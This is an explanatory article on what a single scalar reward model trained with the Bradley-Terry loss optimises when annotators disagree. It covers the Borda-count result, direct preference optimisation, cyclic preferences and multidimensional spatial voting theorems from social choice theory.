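# What a single reward model optimises when people's preferences differ along many dimensions

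## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for preferences to have many dimensions?

A reward model takes a prompt and a possible response and returns a single number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of adjusting a language model after it has learned to predict text. People cannot grade every response the language model produces during training, so they judge a sample, and the reward model extends their judgements to the rest.

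RLHF suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. A chatbot could bluntly tell the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking, or it could warmly acknowledge the stress before suggesting one quick practice run and some rest. Neither reply contains a mistake, and readers will differ over which they prefer. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one of several training stages, along with learning from example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

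### From choices to a number

A reward model is trained on comparisons made by people called annotators. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is; one used with an early version of Anthropic's Claude had an eight-point scale. But Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book that almost everyone reduces these answers to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training.

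The usual way to turn such choices into scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

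*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the standard justification for this formula. Suppose a person attaches a fixed utility to each response, but each judgement adds a random error to each utility. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, then the difference between two of them follows the logistic distribution, which gives the formula above.

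To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces one number. They then adjust its parameters $\theta$ to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss over all recorded choices, where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

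A comparison adds about 0.05 to the loss if the chosen response's reward is 3 higher than the other's, 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, and 3.05 if the chosen response's reward is 3 lower. Minimising the sum therefore means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

The language model itself comes next. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, developers also penalise the language model for drifting away from its starting version. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the training objective is

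$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model's probability distribution over responses and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ for the distribution it started with. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. A large $\beta$ makes the penalty weak. If training reached the exact optimum, the result would be

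$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

so each response keeps its original probability, scaled up or down according to its reward. Take two responses that were equally likely at the start and whose rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 1$ the better one ends up with 52.5% of their combined probability, and with $\beta = 50$ it ends up with 99.3%. As Halpern and colleagues point out, errors that look minor in the reward model can become large ones in the behaviour of the trained model.

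### Why one number assumes a shared standard

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the person judging, so the reward $r(x,y)$ is the same for everyone and the model can represent disagreement only as random error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's assumptions that a single scalar reward determines preferences and that there are no "annotator effects". Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods assume "a ground-truth reward function" that people's preferences reflect, apart from noise.

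Suppose that 60% of comparisons favour the blunt reply over the warm one. Every annotator might lean slightly towards bluntness and choose it six times out of ten, or 60% of annotators might always choose the blunt reply and 40% always the warm one. Either way, the best-fitting reward gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. This gap matches individual annotators' preferences only in the first case. If the data do not record who made each choice, we cannot use them to tell the two cases apart.

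The assumption does little harm where people judge by the same criterion, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that reward modelling has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Where evaluators disagree, the fitting procedure determines how the conflict is resolved. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many people's comparisons yields a score that depends on how developers sampled the comparisons, what model of labelling they assumed and which loss they minimised, rather than a neutral "human preference". The same holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, because it still fits an implicit reward difference.

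Lambert describes preferences as "multidimensional, squashed into one number", and lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length among the dimensions. If every annotator traded warmth against brevity at the same rate, one number could record that trade-off. The difficulty arises when different people want different combinations.

### Responses as points in a space

Political scientists have a model for this situation, which goes back to Duncan Black's work on committees in the 1940s. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, gives a compact account of it. Each option is a point in a space whose axes are the respects in which options differ. For responses to a fixed prompt the axes might be bluntness, caution and length. Each annotator $i$ has an ideal point $v_i$, the position they like best. Under Euclidean preferences, closer is better:

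$$y \succ_i y' \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \lVert y - v_i\rVert < \lVert y' - v_i\rVert.$$

In a plane, two responses are separated by the line that cuts the segment between them in half at a right angle. Each person prefers the response on the same side of that line as their ideal point, so the number of votes for a response is the number of ideal points on its side.

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) also treat annotators as voters and place the alternatives in a space of features. However, they give each annotator a fixed weight on every feature, so an annotator who likes length always wants more of it. Ideal points allow for someone who wants 200 words and dislikes both 20 and 2,000. Dai and Fleisig also point out that a reward model has to score responses nobody has judged, using judgments from annotators who each saw a small sample, whereas an election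 has a fixed list of candidates and voters often rank all of them.

Euclidean preferences are a strong simplification. They make a response that is 100 words too long exactly as bad as one that is 100 words too short, and they give every dimension the same weight. Stretching an axis can correct for a weight that all annotators share, but not for weights that vary from person to person. However, the simplification means that the annotators' ideal points determine all their comparisons, which makes it possible to calculate exactly which point a given method of combining preferences selects.

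Two small groups of annotators serve as running examples.

- **Example one** has seven annotators on a line, which might measure caution, from no caveats at 0 to a great many at 20. Four have their ideal point at 0, two at 10 and one at 20.
- **Example two** has three annotators in a plane, with ideal points A = (0,0), B = (4,0) and C = (0,3). If the first coordinate is bluntness and the second is length, then B wants a blunter reply than A does, and C wants a longer one.

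### Some terms from voting theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works through an election with 21 voters and four candidates that illustrates most of the terms needed. Recast as annotators ranking four responses, W, X, Y and Z, it looks like this:

| Number of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | W, X, Y, Z |
| 5 | W, Y, X, Z |
| 7 | X, Z, Y, W |
| 6 | Y, X, Z, W |

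One response has a **majority preference** over another when more annotators prefer it. Here Y beats X by 11 to 10, W by 13 to 8 and Z by 14 to 7, so Y is the **Condorcet winner**, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. A response's **Copeland score** is the share of the other responses that it beats in these votes. Y scores 1, X scores 2/3, Z scores 1/3 and W scores 0.

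The **Borda score** counts votes where the Copeland score counts victories. It is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the response to an alternative drawn from the comparison distribution $D$, the distribution that supplies the responses shown to annotators:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

If the alternative is equally likely to be any of the other three responses, X scores (13 + 10 + 21)/63, or 0.70, and Y scores (13 + 11 + 14)/63, or 0.60. X comes first because all 21 annotators prefer it to Z, a margin that the Copeland score ignores. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet argued in the eighteenth century over which kind of winner a group should choose, and according to the encyclopedia the debate is still not settled. The choice matters here because, under idealised conditions, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry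 loss ranks responses by Borda score.

The **Pareto set** contains the responses for which no alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. Z is outside it because everyone prefers X. The other three are in it because each is somebody's favourite. With Euclidean preferences, the Pareto set is the convex hull of the ideal points, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. This is because moving a response from outside the hull to the nearest point of the hull brings it closer to every annotator's ideal point. If the ideal points lie on a line, the hull is the segment between the two outermost ones, and if there are three that don't lie on a line, it is a filled triangle.

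The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates a **majority cycle** with an example from Condorcet. One person ranks three options P, Q, R, a second ranks them Q, R, P, and a third ranks them R, P, Q. By two votes to one, the group prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Each option loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner, even though each person's own ranking is consistent. Such cycles cannot occur when preferences are Euclidean on a line, but they can in two or more dimensions, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) notes.

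### Two meanings of "coherent"

A reward model cannot reproduce a majority cycle. For any three responses, the reward differences taken round the loop cancel:

$$\big(r(P)-r(Q)\big) + \big(r(Q)-r(R)\big) + \big(r(R)-r(P)\big) = 0.$$

Dong and colleagues apply this to a cycle in which each option beats the next with probability 2/3, the same proportions as in Condorcet's example. To match the data exactly, each difference in reward would have to equal $\log 2$, and the three would add up to about 2.08 instead of zero. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when the three rewards are equal. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, so its scores don't show that the preferences formed a cycle.

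A reward model's output is always coherent in the sense that it ranks responses from better to worse, possibly with ties but never with cycles. The economist Kenneth Arrow required this of any method for combining preferences, a condition now known as Social Ordering. A reward model meets the condition whatever the annotators prefer, because it scores each response with a real number and real numbers are ordered.

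"Coherent" can also have a more demanding meaning, that the ranking expresses a choice of the group that would stay the same under a different procedure if nobody's preferences changed. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options that fails this test. Borda count, instant runoff and a method called ranked pairs each produce a consistent ranking from the same ballots, but each puts a different option first. Changing the options under comparison can also change the ranking. Removing Z, which was nobody's first choice, from the 21 annotators' list reduces the head-to-head votes for X to 23 and those for Y to 24, so Y overtakes X on Borda score even though no annotator has changed their mind about X and Y.

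Some theorists, following the political scientist William Riker, have concluded from results like these that the popular will is an incoherent idea. Others answer that Arrow's conditions ask too much of a method for combining preferences. A more modest possibility is that whether a group has a popular will depends on how its members' ideal points are arranged. For some arrangements, many reasonable procedures agree, while for others the outcome depends on details such as which responses were on the list. A reward model produces an equally consistent ranking in both cases.

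## What does the training loss learn when annotators disagree?

Halpern and colleagues set out two idealised conditions under which the Bradley-Terry loss produces the Borda ranking. First, developers have unlimited data, so they know exactly what share of annotators prefers each response in every pair. Second, the reward model can give each response any score, independently of the scores it gives the others. Neither condition holds in practice, but the idealisation is useful because it separates the rule by which the loss combines preferences from the errors caused by limited data and limited models.

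### The proof

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Each comparison involves two responses, $y$ and $y'$, drawn independently from the comparison distribution $D$, and $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$. With unlimited data, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim D}\big[P(y\succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big].$$

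The expectation counts every pair in both orders, so it includes the annotators who prefer $y$ and those who prefer $y'$.

To find the best reward for $y$, take a single opponent $y'$ and write $t = r(y)-r(y')$ and $p = P(y\succ y')$. This pair contributes

$$-D(y)\,D(y')\big[\,p\log\sigma(t) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-t)\,\big]$$

to the loss. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, and the derivative of $\log\sigma(-t)$ is $-\sigma(t)$. Raising $r(y)$ therefore changes the contribution at the rate

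$$D(y)\,D(y')\big[\sigma(t)-p\big],$$

where the bracket is the predicted share of votes for $y$ minus the actual share. Adding up over all opponents gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big]-\text{Borda}(y)\Big).$$

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every response, so the best-fitting rewards $r^*$ satisfy

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big)\big].$$

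The left side is how often $y$ wins, and the right side is how often the reward model predicts it will. The fitted model matches each response's overall win rate, although it may be wrong about every individual pair.

Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}[\sigma(t-r^*(y'))]$. This function increases with $t$ because $\sigma$ does, and it is the same for every response because all of them are compared with responses drawn from $D$. Since $\text{Borda}(y) = f(r^*(y))$, one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

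The argument doesn't depend on why annotators choose as they do. $P(y\succ y')$ describes whatever the labels record, so if developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, the same algebra gives a ranking by Copeland score. The argument does assume that the model fits a separate number to each response and that every response is compared with the same mix of other responses.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) tested the result on artificial data. The options were the numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on a coin flip that the reward model could not see. Average utility therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1. The Borda score rises to 0.9 just below the threshold, then drops to 0.45, because an option above the threshold loses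 to almost everything half the time. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores rather than average utility.

### An old result about tournaments

According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Ernst Zermelo proposed the model first, in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments where some pairs of players meet more often than others. His paper included the equation that matches predicted win rates to actual ones. Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered the model and this equation in 1952, and Lester Ford found the equation again in 1957.

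Halpern and colleagues trace this history and point out that the early papers all assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. Under that assumption, the option with the higher true reward wins most of its contests against the other, so majority rule, Copeland and Borda all give the same order and the link to Borda is unremarkable. The link becomes informative when no set of rewards fits the preferences. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the result in nearly the form given above.

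Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this analysis to RLHF. They treat the annotator's identity as one case of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. The labelling instructions are another. One public Anthropic dataset combines comparisons of which response is more helpful with comparisons of which is more harmless. A reward model trained on both combines the two criteria by Borda count, as if they were two groups of voters.

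### Five annotators and three responses

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the Borda ranking differs from the majority preference. The paper's example uses colours, but here the options are responses $x$, $y$ and $z$ to one prompt. Three annotators rank them $x, y, z$ and two rank them $y, z, x$.

Response $x$ beats each of $y$ and $z$ by three votes to two. All five annotators prefer $y$ to $z$. If each vote counts as one point, $x$ has 6 points, $y$ has 7 and $z$ has 2. Each response appears in ten votes, so the Borda scores are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

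If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the rewards are about 1.24 for $x$ and 1.55 for $y$, with $z$ set to 0 by convention.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ over $y$ | 60% | 42% |
| $y$ over $z$ | 100% | 82% |
| $z$ over $x$ | 40% | 22% |

The reward model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer $y$ to $x$, when 60% actually prefer $x$. More data would not help, because the model is already fitted to the exact population shares. It still predicts the overall win rates correctly. For $x$, it predicts 42% against $y$ and 78% against $z$, which average to its Borda score of 60%.

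One can compute these rewards with an iterative procedure that *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) calls Zermelo's algorithm. It works with strengths $w = e^r$ and repeatedly replaces each of them by

$$w(y) \leftarrow \frac{\text{number of votes for } y}{\sum_{y'\neq y} n(y,y')/\big(w(y)+w(y')\big)},$$

where $n(y,y')$ is the number of votes cast on the pair. If all three strengths start equal, the first step makes them proportional to 6, 7 and 2, which are the Borda points. Later steps adjust for the strength of each response's opponents and stretch the ratios to about 3.46, 4.69 and 1, but they leave the order alone.

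### When no finite fit exists

The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite rewards, but such a minimum may not exist. Suppose the two dissenting annotators had ranked the responses $y, x, z$. Then $z$ would never win a vote. Any finite reward for $z$ would still give it some predicted chance of winning, so the loss would keep falling as that reward went towards minus infinity. The reward for $x$ would settle at 0.41 above the reward for $y$.

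Ford's 1957 paper gives the exact condition for avoiding this. However the responses are divided into two groups, each group must contain a response that at least one annotator preferred to a response in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent condition using a graph, in which an arrow runs from one response to another whenever somebody preferred the first. A finite fit exists, and is unique up to an added constant, exactly when one can follow arrows from any response to any other. The five-annotator example meets this condition, since arrows run from $x$ to $y$, from $y$ to $z$ and, because of the two dissenters, from $z$ back to $x$.

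*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) stresses that the condition depends on the outcomes of the comparisons as well as on whether they link all the responses together. It credits Zermelo as well as Ford with proving the condition necessary and sufficient. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) explains that some fitted probabilities reach 0 or 1 when the condition fails.

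Ordinary preference data routinely fail Ford's condition within a single prompt. If a prompt has two responses and one recorded choice, one response has won every comparison, so the ideal gap between their rewards is infinite. In practice, rewards stay finite because the reward model shares parameters across prompts and training stops after a limited number of steps. In their proof, Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$ to the loss, which guarantees a single finite minimum. If annotators see all pairs equally often, the penalised rewards still follow the Borda order, because the penalty only adds a term proportional to $r(y)$ to the equation for the win rate, and that term also increases with the reward.

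### The same ordering without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leads to the Borda ranking too. It starts from the earlier formula for the optimal language model $\pi^*$, solved for the reward:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the language model directly. The constant cancels because the loss depends only on differences between rewards. If the language model can represent any distribution over responses, searching over distributions is equivalent to searching over rewards, so both have the same minimum. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that, with enough data, the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ ranks responses in the same order as the Borda score. It also states that a related method,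 identity preference optimisation, uses the Borda score itself as its objective.

The ordering applies to this ratio, not to the final probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives $x$ a probability of 80% and $y$ and $z$ 10% each. With $\beta = 1$, training on the five annotators' preferences moves these to about 83%, 14% and 3%. The probability of $y$ grows by the largest factor, but $x$ is still the most probable response. With $\beta = 10$, $y$ becomes more than twice as probable as $x$. The final probability of the Borda winner therefore depends on $\beta$, a training setting unrelated to the annotators' preferences.

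The ratios are guaranteed to have the same order as the Borda scores, but not to be proportional to them. With $\beta = 1$, the three ratios in the example are 3.46 to 4.69 to 1, while the Borda scores are 3 to 3.5 to 1. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, therefore overstates the result when it describes the ratio as proportional to the Borda score.

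### What a single score leaves out

In the five-annotator example, the reward model underestimates support for $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$ by 18 percentage points each. The errors must be equal around this loop because each response's overall win rate is correct, so an underestimate against one opponent must cancel an overestimate against another.

Let the margin $m(y,y') = P(y\succ y')-P(y'\succ y)$ be the lead of $y$ over $y'$. Any table of margins splits in exactly one way into two parts that are orthogonal as vectors. One part consists of differences between scores, and the other consists of loops, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which scores cannot represent. Two works from outside AI name these parts. *Towards a "Borda count" for judgment aggregation* (Zwicker, 2011) calls the spaces they belong to the cocycle space and the cycle space. *Statistical ranking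 and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) calls the parts themselves a gradient flow and a cyclic flow.

For three responses, the split is easy to calculate by hand. The cyclic part at each step is the sum of the margins around the loop divided by three. In the example, the margins sum to 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 1, so the cyclic part is 1/3 at each step.

| Comparison | Margin | Scorable part | Cyclic part |
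|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ over $y$ | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| $y$ over $z$ | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| $z$ over $x$ | −0.20 | −0.53 | 0.33 |

The scorable part favours $y$ over $x$ by 0.13, but the cyclic part favours $x$ over $y$ by 0.33, so the majority prefers $x$. Margins can have a substantial cyclic part even when the majority preferences form no cycle. In this group, $x$ beats both $y$ and $z$, and $y$ beats $z$. In Condorcet's three-person cycle from the previous section, by contrast, the margins are entirely cyclic, with no scorable part, so all three rewards come out equal.

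The scorable part matches the Borda scores exactly. Jiang and colleagues look for scores $s$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\{y,y'\}}\big(s(y)-s(y')-m(y,y')\big)^2$$

and show that, if every pair has equal weight, the solution gives each response its average margin. Differences between these scores are proportional to differences between Borda scores. In the example, the gaps between $y$ and $x$, $x$ and $z$, and $y$ and $z$ stand in the ratio 1 to 4 to 5, just like the gaps in Borda points. The match is a property of this least-squares fit. The Bradley-Terry loss measures error on a logistic scale, and its gaps stand in the ratio 1 to 4.07 to 5.07. That is close here, but in general the loss guarantees only the order.

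Jiang and colleagues propose using the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for a ranking. In the example it accounts for 31% of the sum of squared margins. If it is small, the scores explain most of the group's preferences. If it is large, they argue, there is no reason to regard the scorable part as more informative than the cyclic part. They also consider where the inconsistency lies. As a group, food lovers might have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and again among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all prefer the second set to the first. The ranking is then reliable for comparing the two sets but not for ordering the foods within each.

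A developer who wanted such a certificate for a reward model would need comparisons that form closed loops, because the cyclic part shows up only in loops. If each prompt has only two responses, there are no loops, and freely chosen scores can reproduce any split of opinion between them. A good fit to such data is therefore no evidence that a single score would fit the annotators' preferences if they compared more responses.

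### The case for Borda and the case against it

Defenders of Borda would be content with the outcome in the five-annotator example, because response $y$ is everyone's first or second choice, while two annotators rank $x$ last. Borda favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. It also takes margins into account, and all five annotators prefer $y$ to $z$, while only three prefer $x$ to $z$.

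The economist Eric Maskin offers a more principled defence of Borda's rule. One of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how each member ranks those two. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2025) argues that this is too strict because it stops a voting rule from considering how strongly people feel. His weaker condition lets the ranking also depend on how many options each person places between the two. Gendler (2024) explains in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* that this number gives some indication of how strong the preference is. Maskin proves that Borda's rule is the only one that satisfies both the weaker condition and several other conditions that nearly all familiar voting rules meet.

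In the example, the three annotators who prefer $x$ to $y$ rank it one place higher, while the two who prefer $y$ rank it two places higher, with $z$ in between. Adding up these places gives 3 × 1 = 3 for $x$ and 2 × 2 = 4 for $y$, and the difference is $y$'s one-point Borda lead.

A response's place in an annotator's ranking is a crude measure of how strongly the annotator prefers it, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is the share of compared responses that an annotator likes less, averaged over annotators. A response at the top of someone's list therefore counts the same whether they need it badly or mildly favour it. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on university applications. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, to whom the information matters a great deal. The response that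 leaves out the grant gets the higher Borda score. Another difficulty is that the candidates ranked between two others in an election are real contenders, whereas the responses ranked between two others depend on the comparison distribution. Maskin's argument therefore carries over to reward models only to the extent that this distribution gives a sensible measure of preference strength.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that Borda can pass over the option most people like best. Three of the five annotators put $x$ first. Without $z$, $x$ would have won by 60% to 40%, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues find it hard to see why adding an option that everyone ranks below $y$ should reverse that. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes against every rival, so its Borda score is above one half, the average over all responses. But when a language model can produce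 thousands of candidate answers, many may score above average, and training favours the one with the highest score.

Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the two dissenters really rank the responses $y, x, z$ and answer honestly, $x$ gets 8 points and $y$ gets 7. If they lie about just one pair, consistently claiming to prefer $z$ to $x$, then $x$ drops to 6 points and $y$ wins. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that misreporting can benefit annotators under every non-dictatorial rule that picks one winner from three or more possible ones.

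Critics also say that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike, which Shirali and colleagues call "mediocrity promotion". In their example, three equally common types of user judge summaries. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score. The effect is tiny, as a medium summary wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative. Switching to majority rule would not help, because medium summaries beat both alternatives and would still be chosen. The example is therefore an objection to deciding by comparisons that leave out the strength of people's preferences.

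Where Borda and majority rule disagree, the dispute is over whether the cyclic part of the margins should count. In Zwicker's example, 30 voters choose among four options, with 16 preferring $b$ to $a$ and 14 preferring $a$ to $b$. Both rules rank the options $b, a, c, d$. Twelve voters with purely cyclic preferences then join. Three rank the options $a,b,c,d$, three $b,c,d,a$, three $c,d,a,b$ and three $d,a,b,c$, so the newcomers place each option first, second, third and last equally often. The mathematician Donald Saari, whom *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* credits with the most vigorous defence of Borda yet, holds that such a group amounts to a tie and should change nothing. Adding them leaves the Borda ranking unchanged. A supporter of majority rule can reply that nine of the twelve newcomers prefer $a$ to $b$, and that their votes on that question should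 count as much as anyone else's. Under majority rule, their votes move $a$ to the top. With 24 newcomers in the same proportions, $d$ also beats $a$, and no option beats all the others.

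## When does majority preference in several dimensions have a best point?

The dispute between Borda and majority rule presupposes that majority rule has a winner. It does only if some response is unbeaten, meaning that no alternative wins a majority against it. Whether an unbeaten response exists depends on how many dimensions the responses vary in and where the annotators' ideal points lie. The classical theorems treat every point in the space as an available response, and most assume an odd number of voters to avoid ties.

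### On a line, the median wins

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when options lie on a line, the median ideal point beats every other point in a majority vote. The median annotator prefers the median point to any response on its right, and so does everyone further left. Together they are a majority. The same argument works for responses on the left. It holds whenever each annotator has a favourite point and likes responses less the further they lie from it in either direction. Preferences therefore need not be Euclidean, and an annotator can mind extra caveats much more than missing ones.

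In example one, four of the seven annotators have their ideal point at 0, so 0 is the median and beats any other response by at least four votes to three. This would be true even if the other three had their ideal points anywhere else on the scale. If one of the four moved to 10, however, the median would move to 10 as well. There is always a winner, but one person changing their mind can move it a long way.

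Miller shows that if preferences are also Euclidean, the majority prefers whichever of two responses is closer to the median ideal point. The group then ranks all responses as the median annotator does, which rules out cycles. With an even number of annotators, every point between the two middle ideal points is unbeaten.

### Why a second dimension changes the result

In a plane, the counterpart of the median is a median line, which has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. Every direction has one. A response off a median line loses to the nearest point on that line, because that point is closer to everyone whose ideal point is on the line or on its far side, and they are a majority. An unbeaten point must therefore lie on every median line.

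The converse also holds. Suppose every median line passes through $x$. For any rival $y$, one of these lines is at right angles to the segment from $x$ to $y$. The annotators on that line or on the side away from $y$ are a majority, and they prefer $x$. So a point is unbeaten exactly when every median line passes through it. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) credit this result to Charles Plott (1967) and to Otto Davis, Morris DeGroot and Melvin Hinich (1972), among others. Davis, DeGroot and Hinich also proved that if such a point exists, the majority prefers whichever of two responses is closer to it, just as on a line.

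According to Plott, one ideal point must lie at $x$, and the rest must form pairs whose members lie on opposite sides of $x$ on a straight line through it. There are some exceptions when several people share an ideal point. Five annotators with ideal points at (0,0), (10,0), (−10,0), (0,10) and (0,−10) meet this condition, and (0,0) beats every other point.

If the annotator at (10,0) moves to (10,1), the line through (−10,0) and (10,1) has one ideal point above it and two below, so it is a median line. It passes about half a unit above (0,0), and the nearest point on it, roughly (−0.02, 0.50), beats (0,0) by three votes to two. No other point becomes the winner, because a winner must lie on every median line. This line and the vertical median line through (0,0) cross at (0, 0.5), and other median lines miss that point.

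Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, uses a similar picture to explain why Plott's condition is fragile, and works out when an unbeaten point can survive every sufficiently small change in preferences. Under simple majority rule with an odd number of voters, this is possible only in one dimension. With an even number, it is also possible in two dimensions, because a challenger needs more than half the votes, so a tie leaves the existing point unbeaten. In three or more dimensions, an arbitrarily small change in preferences can eliminate any unbeaten point under simple majority rule.

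One way to avoid the problem is to take the median on each dimension separately, which always produces an answer. In example two, where the ideal points are A = (0,0), B = (4,0) and C = (0,3), the median bluntness and median length are both 0, so the outcome is (0,0). But B and C both prefer (1,1), which changes both dimensions at once. The outcome also depends on which dimensions describe the space. If they were instead the sum of bluntness and length, and length minus bluntness, the medians would be 3 and 0, and the outcome would be (1.5, 1.5).

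### A cycle among three responses

Example two has no unbeaten point, because its median lines don't all meet at a single point. Each side of the triangle ABC is a median line, since it contains two ideal points and leaves only one off the line, and the three sides have no point in common. Consider three responses on the edges of this triangle, $p$ = (1,0), $q$ = (2,1.5) and $r$ = (0,2). Their distances from the ideal points are as follows.

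| Annotator | Distance to $p$ | Distance to $q$ | Distance to $r$ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 | $p, r, q$ |
| B | 3.00 | 2.50 | 4.47 | $q, p, r$ |
| C | 3.16 | 2.50 | 1.00 | $r, q, p$ |

A and B prefer $p$ to $r$, A and C prefer $r$ to $q$, and B and C prefer $q$ to $p$. Each response beats one of the others by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. This is Condorcet's cycle again, so a reward model trained equally on all three pairs would give the three responses the same score.

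### How far the cycles extend

One might hope that cycles are confined to a small region where opinion is finely balanced. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that this hope fails for Euclidean preferences. If there are at least two dimensions and no unbeaten point, then for any two points $x$ and $y$ there is a finite sequence

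$$x = z_0,\; z_1,\; \ldots,\; z_k = y$$

in which each point beats the one before it. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to people with any continuous utility functions, provided that no two people's preferences coincide locally. In this more general setting, such a sequence links almost any two points, and it can end at one that is worse for everybody than some alternative.

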